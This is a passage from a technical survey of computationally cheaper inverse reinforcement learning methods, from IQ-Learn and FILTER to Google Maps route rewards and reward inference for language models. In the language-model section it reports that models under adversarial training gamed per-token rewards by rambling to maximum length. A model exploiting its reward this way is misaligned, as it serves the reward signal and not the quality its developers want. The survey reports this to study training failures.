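Zeng and colleagues used this to prove that over $K$ rounds, with a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, the average squared gradient shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. Halving that average takes four times as many rounds. They describe this as the first finite-time guarantee for IRL with nonlinear rewards. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, a gradient of zero means the weights are the best available, but with a neural network the learner may stop at a reward that is better than similar rewards but not the best overall.

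The proof also assumes that the learner knows the exact values of its current policy in every round, but in practice the learner only estimates them with a few noisy updates. And the proof counts rounds, not interactions with the environment, so the exponential lower bound on exploration still applies.

Zeng and colleagues tested the algorithm on five simulated robots with one demonstration each, averaging over six runs. With a reward that depended on states and actions, it reached between 80% and 98% of the demonstrator's score. GAIL reached between 19% and 78%, and behavioral cloning reached at most 13%.

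### Starting from the demonstrator's states

A learner that makes small updates still has to explore until it finds rewards. The demonstrations could shorten this search, since they show which states a good policy visits. Swamy and colleagues therefore start the learner's practice runs in those states.

One of their algorithms works backwards from the last step. It first places the learner where the demonstrator was just before that step, lets it try random actions, and picks a policy for the step that does about as well as the demonstrator under every candidate reward. It then moves the learner one step earlier, where the learner again tries random actions, then follows the policies already learned for the later steps until the task ends. The algorithm repeats this back to the start.

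The tree from the lower bound is 20 forks deep, with 4 branches at each fork. The learner starts at the demonstrator's last fork and tries each branch once to see where it leads. It then moves back one fork, where four more trials are enough because it already knows how to finish from the last one. Continuing this way to the top takes about 80 trials, while a search from the top may have to visit 1.1 trillion leaves.

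In general, the number of interactions needed for one time step is at most on the order of

$$\log\!\left(\frac{|\Pi||\mathcal{F}|}{\delta}\right) \frac{T^3 |A|^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

where $|\Pi|$ and $|\mathcal{F}|$ are the numbers of candidate policies and rewards, $\epsilon$ is the permitted error and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. Since there are $T$ time steps, the total grows with $T^4$. With 4 actions and 20 steps, $T^4|A|^2$ is about 2.6 million, and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 multiplies this by 100. That is a lot of practice for a short task, but doubling the length of the task multiplies it by 16, whereas $|A|^T$ would be squared.

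Learning a separate policy for every time step is awkward when a task has a thousand steps, so a second algorithm learns a single policy. It picks a random moment from a demonstration and places the learner there. The learner takes one random action, then follows its current policy to the end. The totals from these runs show which actions to favour in the states the demonstrator visited.

Neither algorithm has to find the best policy for any candidate reward. The candidates are used to find differences between the learner and the demonstrator, and the demonstrator does badly under some of them. A learner that does as well as the demonstrator under every candidate will also do as well under the true reward. Swamy and colleagues at first overlooked this for the versions that search for a policy in the inner loop, and wrongly concluded in an earlier draft of their paper that resets would not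 help those versions.

However, these algorithms may reintroduce compounding errors. With an average training error of $\bar\epsilon$, the learner's return can fall short of the demonstrator's by up to $\bar\epsilon T^2$, a bound that Swamy and colleagues proved is tight. The learner is trained to choose actions only in the demonstrator's states, so one early mistake can take it to a state it wasn't trained on. Unlike cloning, these algorithms observe where each mistake leads, so they can at least favour harmless mistakes.

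FILTER, their practical method, mixes the two ways of starting. With probability $\alpha$ a practice run begins in one of the demonstrator's states, and otherwise it begins at the usual start. Its loss is at most

$$\min\left(\bar\epsilon\, T^2, \;\bar\epsilon_{RL}\, T\right)$$

where $\bar\epsilon_{RL}$ is the error measured from the usual start. This says little about how a particular mixture will perform, because training on a mixture of two kinds of start doesn't guarantee a small error on either. Swamy and colleagues tried and failed to prove something stronger.

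FILTER is the reward learner that did better than cloning in the tests with 25 demonstrations. On four of five tasks, it also found good policies with significantly fewer interactions than an improved version of GAIL, with every experiment repeated using 10 random seeds. On the walking robots, FILTER worked best with $\alpha$ at 0.5, perhaps because a robot has to learn to speed up before it can match the demonstrator's gait. In large mazes, where exploration is the main difficulty, it worked best when every run began in a demonstrator's state. The experiments measured only how well the learner performed, so they don't show whether the inferred rewards were good.

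FILTER also requires an environment that can start from any recorded state. Most simulators can do this, but a real car can't restart in the middle of a junction at 40 kilometres an hour. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes another way to reduce exploration. The method trains the inner loop on stored data from the demonstrator and from earlier versions of the learner. It uses reinforcement learning methods designed for fixed datasets, which keep the policy close to behaviour already in the data. New practice runs add to these data, so the learner can still learn to recover from small mistakes.

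An even better method would explore efficiently without compounding errors. In *Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Compounding Errors*, Espinosa Dice, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a competitive policy in the worst case without further assumptions. They then gave a sufficient assumption, called reward-agnostic policy completeness. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* defines this to mean that, for every candidate reward, the learner's set of policies includes one that captures nearly all of the improvement possible in the states the demonstrator visits.

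This assumption is weaker than requiring perfect imitation. A robot with shorter legs than the walker can't copy the walker's stride, but it may still have a good way to cross each square. The assumption is hard to check in advance, though, because it must hold for every reward in the candidate set.

### Reading the reward off long-run values

Planning computes long-run values from a reward, which can take hundreds of sweeps, but computing the reward from those values takes a single subtraction. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) presents a method based on this difference.

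Li and colleagues' proof about fine-tuning used the same subtraction for text. With discounting and uncertain outcomes, it becomes

$$r(s, a) = Q(s, a) - \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right]$$

where $V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s, a)}$, as before. Every table of $Q$ values therefore belongs to exactly one reward function, and the best policy for that reward is already in the table, because $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$. A learner that searches over $Q$ has a reward and its best policy at every moment, so nothing remains for an inner loop to do.

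The objective also matches the one in the fine-tuning proof, the demonstrator's return minus the ideal agent's, with discounting added:

$$\max_Q \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(Q(s_t, a_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1})\big)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[V(s_0)\right]$$

Garg and colleagues add a penalty on large rewards and prove that the objective is concave in $Q$, so a search over a full table of $Q$ values can't get stuck at a local maximum that falls short of the global one. This guarantee no longer holds when a neural network replaces the table.

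In the yard, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 4.2$, the first step of the dry route has a $Q$ value of −5, and the square it leads to has a value of −4. The difference is −1, the penalty for one step. If the first step of the direct route lands in the mud, its $Q$ value is −7.2 and the next square's value is −2, so the difference is −5.2, the penalty for one step plus the mud.

The single subtraction becomes less exact when the actions are continuous, such as the forces on a robot's joints. The learner can't add up $e^{Q}$ over infinitely many actions, so Garg and colleagues train a separate policy alongside $Q$ and update the two in turn. This brings back a small loop in the problems where solving the full reinforcement learning problem takes longest.

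In imitation tests on Atari games, with 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn matched the expert at Space Invaders and came close at Pong and Breakout. It needed about 300,000 steps, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward takes over a million, and GAIL was still close to random play after a million. The robot results are harder to interpret because two groups got different scores with the same methods. The table shows scores after a single demonstration, as a percentage of the demonstrator's score.

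| Robot | GAIL, tested by Garg and colleagues | GAIL, tested by Zeng and colleagues | IQ-Learn, tested by Garg and colleagues | IQ-Learn, tested by Zeng and colleagues | Maximum-likelihood IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 92% | 78% | 100% | 83% | 87% |
| Half-cheetah | 60% | 65% | 100% | 82% | 80% |
| Walker | 76% | 21% | 97% | 74% | 84% |
| Ant | 49% | 19% | 93% | – | 84% |
| Humanoid | 4% | 56% | 98% | – | 98% |

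Zeng and colleagues found IQ-Learn unstable to train, so for the ant and the humanoid they reported the original paper's scores instead of their own. This makes their comparison on the ant misleading, because the two experiments used different demonstrators. Their algorithm had the higher raw score, but it reached 84% of its demonstrator's score (4,984 of 5,926), while IQ-Learn reached 93% (4,363 of 4,700). GAIL's results on the humanoid range from 4% to 56%, so differences of ten or twenty points between methods may reflect how carefully each group tuned them.

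### The dynamics inside the values

A reward function describes what the walker dislikes, but a $Q$ value also depends on how the yard is laid out. The fence made the dry route two steps longer. This left $w_1$ and $w_2$ unchanged but lowered the $Q$ value of going around from −5 to −7, so no single table of $Q$ values is right in both yards.

Swamy and colleagues object that methods based on $Q$ use data and computation to learn the dynamics, then filter them out when they extract the reward. They also doubt that such a method would give consistent rewards when the recordings come from environments with different dynamics, but a learner needs such recordings to resolve the ambiguity in the reward.

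The filtering also magnifies errors. If rewards are around 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, long-run values are around 100. A 1% error in one of these values is then as large as the reward, unless a similar error in the next state's value cancels it.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics and can't simply be moved to a new environment, which fits IQ-Learn's failure on the damaged ant. On the hopper, they found a correlation of 0.99 between the inferred and true rewards, but they measured it in the environment where the method had trained, and shaped rewards do no harm there.

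### One pass with no loop

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, remove even the alternating updates. They begin by cloning the demonstrator with a diffusion policy, which starts from a random action and refines it step by step into one the demonstrator might take. To do this, it has to learn in which direction to adjust any action to make it more likely, and that direction is the gradient of $\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Under noisy rationality, with rewards in units of the noise,

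$$\nabla_a \log \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla_a \big(Q(s, a) - V(s)\big) = \nabla_a Q(s, a)$$

because $V(s)$ doesn't depend on the action. The cloned policy therefore supplies the slope of $Q$ in every direction. (The full method also subtracts the slope of a simple reference policy.)

The slope of $Q$ doesn't determine its height, so in each state $Q$ could be higher or lower by some offset $b(s)$. The second stage chooses offsets that keep the implied rewards small and make the value zero once the task has ended. The third stage subtracts the next state's value from $Q$ to obtain the reward. Each stage runs once and uses only stored recordings from the demonstrator and the reference policy.

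The second stage's preference for small rewards is a convention that may fail under new dynamics, because adding $b(s)$ to the values changes the reward by a shaping term, $b(s) - \gamma b(s')$. Chen and colleagues tested the rewards only in the original environments, where their average correlation with the true rewards was 0.77, compared with 0.69 for the best of eight other methods.

They also timed every method, giving all of them the same budget of steps. The loop-free times below include training the diffusion policy.

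| Task | Loop-free method | Fastest other method | IQ-Learn | Maximum-likelihood IRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.43 hours | 1.38 hours | 6.88 hours | 9.76 hours |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 1.87 hours | 3.33 hours | 13.72 hours | 18.42 hours |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 0.62 hours | 1.57 hours | 8.55 hours | 9.50 hours |
| Turning a pen in a robot hand | 1.71 hours | 3.79 hours | 14.88 hours | 18.52 hours |

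IQ-Learn and maximum-likelihood IRL, which were designed to avoid the inner loop, were the slowest on all four tasks. On the small maze and block-pushing tasks, the fastest competing method was adversarial IRL, which still trains a policy against a discriminator. But comparing methods over a fixed number of steps measures only the time per step. It doesn't show whether a method needs, say, a third as many steps to reach a good reward, and needing fewer steps was IQ-Learn's main advantage on Atari.

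The loop-free method needs demonstrations that cover the task densely. Its results got worse when Chen and colleagues cut the demonstrations to half and then a quarter, because the slopes are reliable only near actions the demonstrator took. The method also produces a reward but no policy trained on it, so they had to run reinforcement learning once for each reward they tested in the mazes and the kitchen.

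### Distributions over values instead of rewards

The subtraction saves even more computation in Bayesian IRL, where the learner has to consider thousands of rewards. ValueWalk, a sampler from 2024, proposes new $Q$ values instead of proposing new weights and planning for each. It computes the probability of the demonstrations directly from the $Q$ values, and uses the subtraction to find the reward they imply and how probable that reward is under the prior.

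On the 20-by-20 grid, solving for the values took about 690 sweeps, while computing rewards from values takes the equivalent of one. Each sample therefore takes several hundred times less computation, but the sampler still needs a large number of samples, and that number grows with the size of the problem.

Variational inference replaces sampling with curve fitting. The developer picks a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves with an adjustable centre and width, and uses gradient descent to find the member closest to the true posterior. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to Bayesian IRL in 2021 with a method called AVRIL, which learns a distribution over rewards but only a single estimate of $Q$. Since one set of $Q$ values implies one reward, the learner becomes overconfident if the two are tied together too tightly, and its distribution over rewards stays at the prior if they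 are tied too loosely.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, fit a distribution over the $Q$ values directly. A neural network gives each state and action a mean value, a spread and a position in an abstract space. Pairs close together in this space have correlated values. The correlations matter because the values of neighbouring states depend on each other. The distribution over rewards then follows from the subtraction.

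One difficulty is that the subtraction involves the best action in the next state, and the maximum of several bell curves is not a bell curve. Bajgar and colleagues use a 1961 formula by Clark to take the maximum of two curves at a time, replacing each result with the bell curve that has the same mean and spread.

QVIRL was tested on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five short demonstrations in each. If a learner's uncertainty is well calibrated, its 90% intervals should contain the true reward 90% of the time. The returns in the table are scaled so that random behaviour scores 0 and optimal behaviour scores 100.

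| Method | True reward inside the 90% interval | Return of the resulting policy |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk (sampling) | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

QVIRL also learned from raw screen images, which Bajgar and colleagues say no Bayesian IRL method had done before. With 20 demonstrations it scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, close to IQ-Learn's 20.0 and 740. Cloning scored 19.1 and 597 without inferring a reward, so these games are a weak test of whether inferring one helps. Nobody can sample the true posterior for an Atari game, so it is unclear whether QVIRL's uncertainty estimates are as accurate there as on the grids.

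Even on the grids, QVIRL described the worst cases less well than the average ones. Bajgar and colleagues used each method to produce a cautious policy and measured the policy's average return over the worst 10% of plausible rewards. ValueWalk's policy scored 62.1 and QVIRL's scored 49.7. A machine that is supposed to ask before doing something harmful needs an accurate picture of those worst cases. If it uses QVIRL, it also needs data from outside the demonstrations, such as runs of its own policy, because QVIRL fits its uncertainty only where it has data.

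### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

A developer can also avoid planning by asking people a different question. Instead of demonstrating a task, a person watches two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe the usual way to learn from such choices. It assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

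$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards within each clip. The learner adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is ordinary supervised learning. Both clips are already on record, so the learner only has to add up rewards along them, and never has to work out what an ideal agent would do. Reinforcement learning comes in once, after the reward is ready.

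Comparisons can also determine weights that demonstrations don't. The ten crossings showed that $w_2 - 2w_1$ is about 2.2 but not what either weight is. Suppose someone offers the walker a choice between five steps on dry ground and four steps with a pause, and the walker picks the pause 73% of the time. The log-odds of 73% are about 1, so $w_1$ is about 1 and $w_2$ is about 4.2, provided the walker's answers are as noisy as the walker's routes.

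But people may not judge a clip by its total reward. Three steps towards the door and three steps away from it take the same effort, so both clips have a total reward of −3 when $w_1$ is 1. Anyone who knows the walker is going to the door will prefer the first clip. The learner can fit that preference only by giving squares near the door a higher reward. If the door moves, a machine with this reward will still go towards where the door used to be.

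Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, which is how much worse the clip leaves the walker than the best possible behaviour would have. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip from state $s_0$ to state $s_n$ is

$$V^*(s_0) - \big(R + V^*(s_n)\big)$$

where $V^*$ is the value under the best policy. On dry ground, three steps towards the door have a regret of 0. Three steps away have a regret of 6, for the wasted steps and the walk back.

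In a grid world experiment, regret predicted people's preferences better than total reward did and led to policies that served those preferences better. With unlimited comparisons generated by regret, a learner can provably find a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Comparisons generated by total reward don't guarantee this in some settings. For example, when people choose without any noise, their choices show which clip is better but not by how much.

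$V^*$ depends on the reward that the learner is trying to find, so to compute regret exactly, the learner has to plan for every candidate reward, which brings back the inner loop. Knox and colleagues used an approximation in their experiments. Learning from comparisons can avoid this planning by ignoring where a clip ends, but this can also make it get the reward wrong.

### Large state spaces

Some of these methods work in practice on problems with far too many states to list, but their experiments don't show how much data IRL needs as the number of states grows. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) studied this theoretically in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* Many theorists avoid choosing among rewards by trying to find every reward that makes the demonstrator optimal. The paper proves that the number of samples of the demonstrator's behaviour needed for this grows at least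 in proportion to the number of states, even in a linear Markov decision process, where the rewards and the dynamics are weighted sums of a few known features.

The trouble is that the usual goal accepts or rejects each reward outright, so one unseen action can change the answer. Lazzati and colleagues instead measure how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal under a given reward:

$$C(r) = J^*(r) - J_E(r)$$

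Here $J^*(r)$ is the best achievable expected return and $J_E(r)$ is the demonstrator's. For a walker who always goes around the mud, the weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 1.9$ give a shortfall of 0.1, while $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 0$ give a shortfall of 2.

A reward can have a small shortfall and still be wrong, as one of their examples shows. A diner always picks a muffin, likes cake almost as much and hates soup. One candidate reward puts cake just above the muffin, and another puts soup just above the muffin and cake at the bottom. Both have a shortfall of 0.01, because the diner's choices don't show how cake compares with soup.

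Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, first explores the environment thoroughly without any reward. After that, it can test any reward without further interaction. It estimates $J_E(r)$ from the demonstrations and $J^*(r)$ by planning with the data from its exploration. In a linear process with $d$ features and tasks of $H$ steps, the number of exploratory runs it needs is at most on the order of

$$\frac{H^5 d}{\epsilon^2}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

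up to logarithmic factors. The number of states doesn't appear. The bound can still be large. For 10 features, 20 steps, an error of 1 and 95% confidence, it comes to about 400 million runs before constants.

CATY-IRL explores once for all rewards, which saves interactions, but it still has to plan for each reward it tests, so a developer with a thousand candidates has to run the planner a thousand times. Lazzati and colleagues describe the linear assumption as too strong for many real problems, and they ran no experiments.

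### Where the work goes

| Approach | Reinforcement learning left during inference | What it requires | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided cost learning, GAIL | Some policy updates for each reward update | Interaction with the environment | Stability; GAIL also gives up a usable reward |
| Maximum-likelihood IRL | One policy improvement for each reward update | Interaction, and slow changes to the reward | A guarantee of the best reward, unless it is linear in its features |
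| FILTER | Practice runs, some from recorded states | A simulator that can start in any recorded state | Protection from compounding errors, if it relies mainly on resets |
| IQ-Learn | None with few actions, policy updates with continuous ones | Demonstrations, and usually interaction | A reward separate from the dynamics |
| Loop-free IRL | None | Dense demonstrations and other recordings | Evidence for its choice of offsets |
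| ValueWalk, QVIRL | No full solve for each reward considered | Known dynamics or recorded transitions | Scale in ValueWalk, exactness in QVIRL |
| Comparisons by total reward | None | Many human judgements | Information about where each clip leads |
| CATY-IRL | One planning problem for each reward tested | Thorough exploration and a linear process | Tests on real tasks |

Methods that work from $Q$ values remove the repeated reinforcement learning, at least when the actions are few enough to sum over, because the demonstrator has already done the planning and the learner reverses it. Comparing clips by total reward also removes it, but shifts much of the work to the people who judge the clips. Alternating updates to the reward and the policy spread the reinforcement learning over the whole inference. If the policy keeps up with the changing reward, the total computation may be closer to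 one long training run than to hundreds, but the learner still has to explore. Resets sharply reduce this exploration, but the developer has to build a simulator.

All of these methods leave at least one planning problem, because a machine that uses an inferred reward in a new yard must still find a good route there. That is acceptable for a value learner, since the reward was inferred to allow planning under new conditions. The ambiguity in the reward is a bigger problem for the fastest methods. IQ-Learn and the loop-free method resolve it by penalizing large rewards, which takes almost no computation, but evidence about the walker's real preferences would require demonstrations in several yards.

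## Reward inference at scale: road networks and language models

Most experiments on reducing the computation needed for reward inference used small grids, simulated robots or video games. Two much larger problems, choosing routes on the world's roads and writing text with a language model, better show whether computation is a real obstacle. The learner knows the dynamics of both exactly, because a turn leads to a known road and a new token extends the text in a known way. But planning takes less computation on a map, because many routes pass through the same junctions, while texts that differ stay different as tokens are added.

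### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* covers about 200 million road segments, compared with 300,000 in the Pittsburgh study by Ziebart and colleagues. The demonstrations came from two weeks of trips by people using the app's navigation, and they included 110 million routes for training and 10 million for evaluation. An average car trip lasted 13 minutes and crossed about 100 segments. The reward function had 360 million parameters and used features such as predicted travel time, distance, road surface and speed limit.

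Barnes and colleagues compared the inferred reward with a hand-tuned one, which combined predicted travel time with penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. They counted a recommended route as correct only if it matched the traveller's route from start to finish.

| Trips | Hand-tuned reward | Inferred reward | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, worldwide | 42.8% | 49.6% | 15.9% |
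| Mopeds and other two-wheelers, nine metropolitan areas | 44.8% | 55.6% | 24.1% |

Even with the inferred reward, half of the worldwide recommendations differed somewhere from the route the driver took. But a perfect match over 100 segments is a strict test, because one different turn fails it. A more lenient measure, the overlap between the recommended and actual routes, showed a smaller gain for cars, from 69% to 72%.

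Training the worldwide model took 1.4 GPU-years, or about 12,000 hours of computing on one graphics processor, spread over a large cluster. That is roughly 0.4 seconds of processor time for each training route. Barnes and colleagues described the work as the largest published study of IRL in a real-world setting up to then, so repeated planning did not stop them from working at that scale.

The trips are imperfect evidence of what drivers prefer. Every driver in the data was using a navigation app, so some probably took roads because the app suggested them. A reward inferred from these trips may partly reproduce the app's earlier recommendations.

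### Making the planning cheap

Maximum entropy IRL has to add up all the routes to a destination, and the standard way of doing this spreads outwards from the destination by one segment per sweep. Barnes and colleagues start with a better guess. An ordinary shortest-path search quickly finds the best single route from every segment to the destination, and the return of that route serves as the first estimate of the segment's value, $v_0(s)$. They then improve the estimates with a limited number of sweeps, $H$:

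$$v_h(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{\,r(s,a) + v_{h-1}(s')}, \qquad h = 1, \dots, H$$

In the yard, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 4.2$, the best route from the first square is the dry one, with a return of −5. The exact value, which also includes the muddy route, is $\log(e^{-5} + e^{-7.2})$, or about −4.9. The shortest-path estimate of −5 is off by only about 0.1, and one sweep corrects it. The standard method starts with a value of minus infinity everywhere except at the door, and takes five sweeps to include the dry route.

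In the resulting model, the driver chooses noisily among all routes for the next $H$ segments and then follows the single best route to the destination. Setting $H = 1$ gives the formula from Bayesian IRL, and removing the limit on $H$ gives maximum entropy IRL. Accuracy was highest at $H = 10$, where training was also 70% faster than with maximum entropy IRL. Limiting $H$ also keeps the sum over routes from becoming infinite. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan similarly, weighing nearby alternatives and approximating the rest, but the evidence is thin because accuracy was only about 0.2 percentage points higher than with the next-best method.

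Barnes and colleagues also divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each, so that many processors could work in parallel. To compress the map, they merged each segment that had only one exit with the next segment, since the driver had no choice to make there. They also split junctions with unusually many exits into several simpler ones, because the computer reserves as much memory for every junction as the largest one needs. Merging and splitting together made training 2.7 times faster in the test areas, with almost no effect on accuracy.

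They rejected a design that needed even less computation, in which the learner would only rank the five or so routes that the existing service suggests. This would have removed most of the planning, but drivers often took a route that was not among them.

Scale is also a practical reason to learn a reward instead of a policy. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of actions needs a separate entry for every destination. With 200 million segments and three possible turns at the end of each, a table of rewards has 600 million entries, while a table of actions for every destination has about $10^{17}$. A neural network could compress either table, but Google would still have to run a learned policy at every junction of every requested route. It can instead compute the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with a fast search.

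All of this depends on having a map, because a shortest-path search works only if the learner knows in advance where every action leads. The search is simplest when each action has one certain outcome. A robot learning to move around an unfamiliar building has no such map and still has to explore, so Google's result doesn't contradict Swamy and colleagues' exponential lower bound.

### Preferences and map errors

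The form of the reward function affected accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did. In the nine metropolitan areas, Barnes and colleagues tried several forms with the same algorithm for car trips:

| Reward function | Parameters worldwide | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | – | 42.7% |
| Weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Neural network on road features | 144,000 | 46.3% |
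| Neural network plus a separate number for every road segment | 360 million | 50.3% |

The separate numbers account for more than half of the total gain. They let the learner raise or lower the reward of a single road segment, whatever its features, and some of the largest adjustments had little to do with what drivers like. In Nottingham, the map marked the best route as private property because of a gate that is never closed, so the hand-tuned reward sent people on a long, narrow detour. Drivers in the demonstrations went through the gate, and the learner gave that segment a large positive adjustment. In Spokane, the map marked a stretch of road as drivable although flexible posts blocked it, and the learner gave it a large negative adjustment.

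This result is useful for navigation, because the app recommends better routes whether the adjustment reflects a preference or a mistake in the map. It is a problem for anyone who wants to use the reward to learn what people value. Nottingham's drivers use the gated road because they know the map is wrong about it, not because they like the gate, and the learner could represent that knowledge only in the reward. If the owner closed the gate for good, the stored reward would keep favouring the blocked road until new trips corrected it.

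A reward trained in one region predicted routes less well in other regions. Barnes and colleagues attribute this to local preferences, but some of the drop could also come from local map errors or from features missing from the data. The study doesn't separate these explanations, and the difference would matter for a machine that had to act somewhere new.

### Language models before reasoning

Two texts that differ in an early token remain different however they continue, so the possible texts form a tree like the one in Swamy and colleagues' lower bound. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of 20 tokens, so the learner can't search the tree for the best path or sweep over its states. To find out how the current policy behaves, it has to generate texts one token at a time, which is slow.

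*Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) measures how much time this adds to training. It compares copying with two kinds of IRL on three sizes of T5, an older family of Google language models, the largest with about 3 billion parameters. The table shows milliseconds per training step.

| Work in one step | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
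|---|---|---|---|
| Copying update | 189 | 422 | 1,031 |
| Soft-Q update | 196 | 606 | 1,355 |
| Adversarial update (GAIL) | 451 | 1,064 | 1,410 |
| Generating new texts | 443 | 1,345 | 1,823 |

Each GAIL step has to generate new texts as well as perform its own update, so it took three to six times as long as a step of copying. The soft-Q method can learn from the recorded texts alone, and when it did, it took at most 44% longer than copying. These ratios are slightly too high because the IRL methods processed larger batches.

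The soft-Q method here is a version of IQ-Learn that Wulfmeier and colleagues rewrote as copying with a penalty. For each recorded token, the learner minimises

$$\lambda \big(V(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2 - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The last term is the ordinary copying objective. The bracket is the reward that the model's scores imply for the token, so the objective favors explanations with small rewards. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives plain copying. If $\lambda$ is positive, the equivalence that Li and colleagues proved for fine-tuning no longer covers the method.

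With the penalty, the models did slightly better on most tasks and produced more varied outputs. In English-to-German translation with PaLM 2, a newer Google model, the score for overlap with reference translations rose from 32.3 to 34.6. On the smallest training sets for summarisation, the copier got worse as training continued, but the soft-Q learner did not.

When the soft-Q learner also trained on its own generated texts, it scored only slightly better on mathematics problems, though its answers became more varied. Such practice helps more in robotics. Wulfmeier and colleagues explain the difference with a small artificial environment. Practice there raised the agent's success rate by over 11% if the agent could return after a wrong turn, but made much less difference if wrong turns were final. A language model that appends tokens can't delete a mistake, so it has less to learn about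 recovering from one.

Adversarial training was much harder to run. With T5, GAIL had to start from a model that had already learned by copying, and with PaLM 2 it was very difficult to stabilise. One reason is that a language model controls when its text ends. If the discriminator's rewards are negative, the model gets the best return by ending the text at once. If they are positive, every extra token adds to the return. At 0.1 per token, for example, a rambling 60-token summary gets a return of 6, while a good 20-token summary gets 2. Wulfmeier and colleagues saw this problem with positive rewards in summarisation, where the model often wrote until it reached the maximum length and the quality of the summaries dropped. Adding the copying objective back to training helped.

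They also checked whether the inferred rewards were informative. They had the models generate texts, added up the implied rewards for each text and computed the rank correlation with the usual score for the task:

| Task | Soft-Q reward | Reward implied by plain copying |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising online posts | 0.41 to 0.65 | −0.05 to −0.04 |
| Translation | 0.43 | −0.05 to −0.01 |
| School mathematics | 0.17 | −0.02 to 0.04 |

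The near-zero correlations in the last column support the view that the reward implied by ordinary fine-tuning adds nothing useful. The soft-Q rewards are clearly better, but a correlation of 0.17 is weak, and the scores for summaries and translations measure overlap with a reference text, not whether a reader would like the result. Wulfmeier and colleagues got consistent correlations across tasks only with the more computationally demanding version of the method, in which the learner generates its own texts during training.

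### Inferring a reward for reasoning

Newer language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this creates a problem for copying when the demonstrations contain only answers. Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the expert's answer and $z$ the reasoning. To make the expert's answer more probable, a copier would have to add up all the reasoning that might lead to it:

$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_{z} \pi(a, z \mid q)$$

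This sum is far too large to compute. Developers usually avoid computing it by using reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that rewards the model when its final answer is correct. Verifiers exist for much of mathematics and programming, but not for essays or financial analyses. Two papers from late 2025 describe how to infer the missing reward from demonstrations.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, train one language model in two roles, a policy and a critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic sees that answer next to the expert's, without labels, and has to pick the expert's or call a tie. The critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice, and the policy gets 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer. The system, called RARO, updates both roles together by reinforcement learning.

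The tie option solves a general problem with discriminators. As the policy gets closer to the expert, the critic can only guess, and its random guesses give the policy a noisy reward. In the mathematics experiments, a tie gave the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6. If the critic has a 90% chance of picking the expert's answer, its expected reward for choosing is 0.9, which is better than a tie. If its chance is only 50%, a tie gives it a higher reward than guessing, and the policy gets a steady 0.6.

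Cai and colleagues tested this on three tasks with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of about 100,000 mathematics problems. In the third task, the model writes a poem on a given theme, and GPT-5 judges whether it is better than a published one on the same theme. The table shows the percentage of correct answers or, for poetry, of comparisons won.

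| Task and model size | Copying answers | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 40.4 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 37.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 49.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9 | 5.1 | 25.0 | – |

The critic was also useful after training, because it could choose among the model's answers. A model trained only to copy demonstrations has no comparable way to do this. When the 7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

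The table makes the comparison with copying look fairer than it is. DeepMath includes worked reasoning, but Cai and colleagues discarded it because their method doesn't use it. The models trained to copy therefore learned only from bare answers or from explanations the untrained model had generated. They might have done much better if trained on the worked reasoning.

The mathematics tasks also give the critic something close to a verifier, because it receives the correct answer alongside the policy's. If the two match, a tie is the natural verdict, and if they differ, the critic only has to work out which is right. Poetry is a better test of the method's purpose because it has no correct answers. RARO's advantage over copying was largest on poetry, but another language model judged the poems, and the study doesn't show that human readers would agree.

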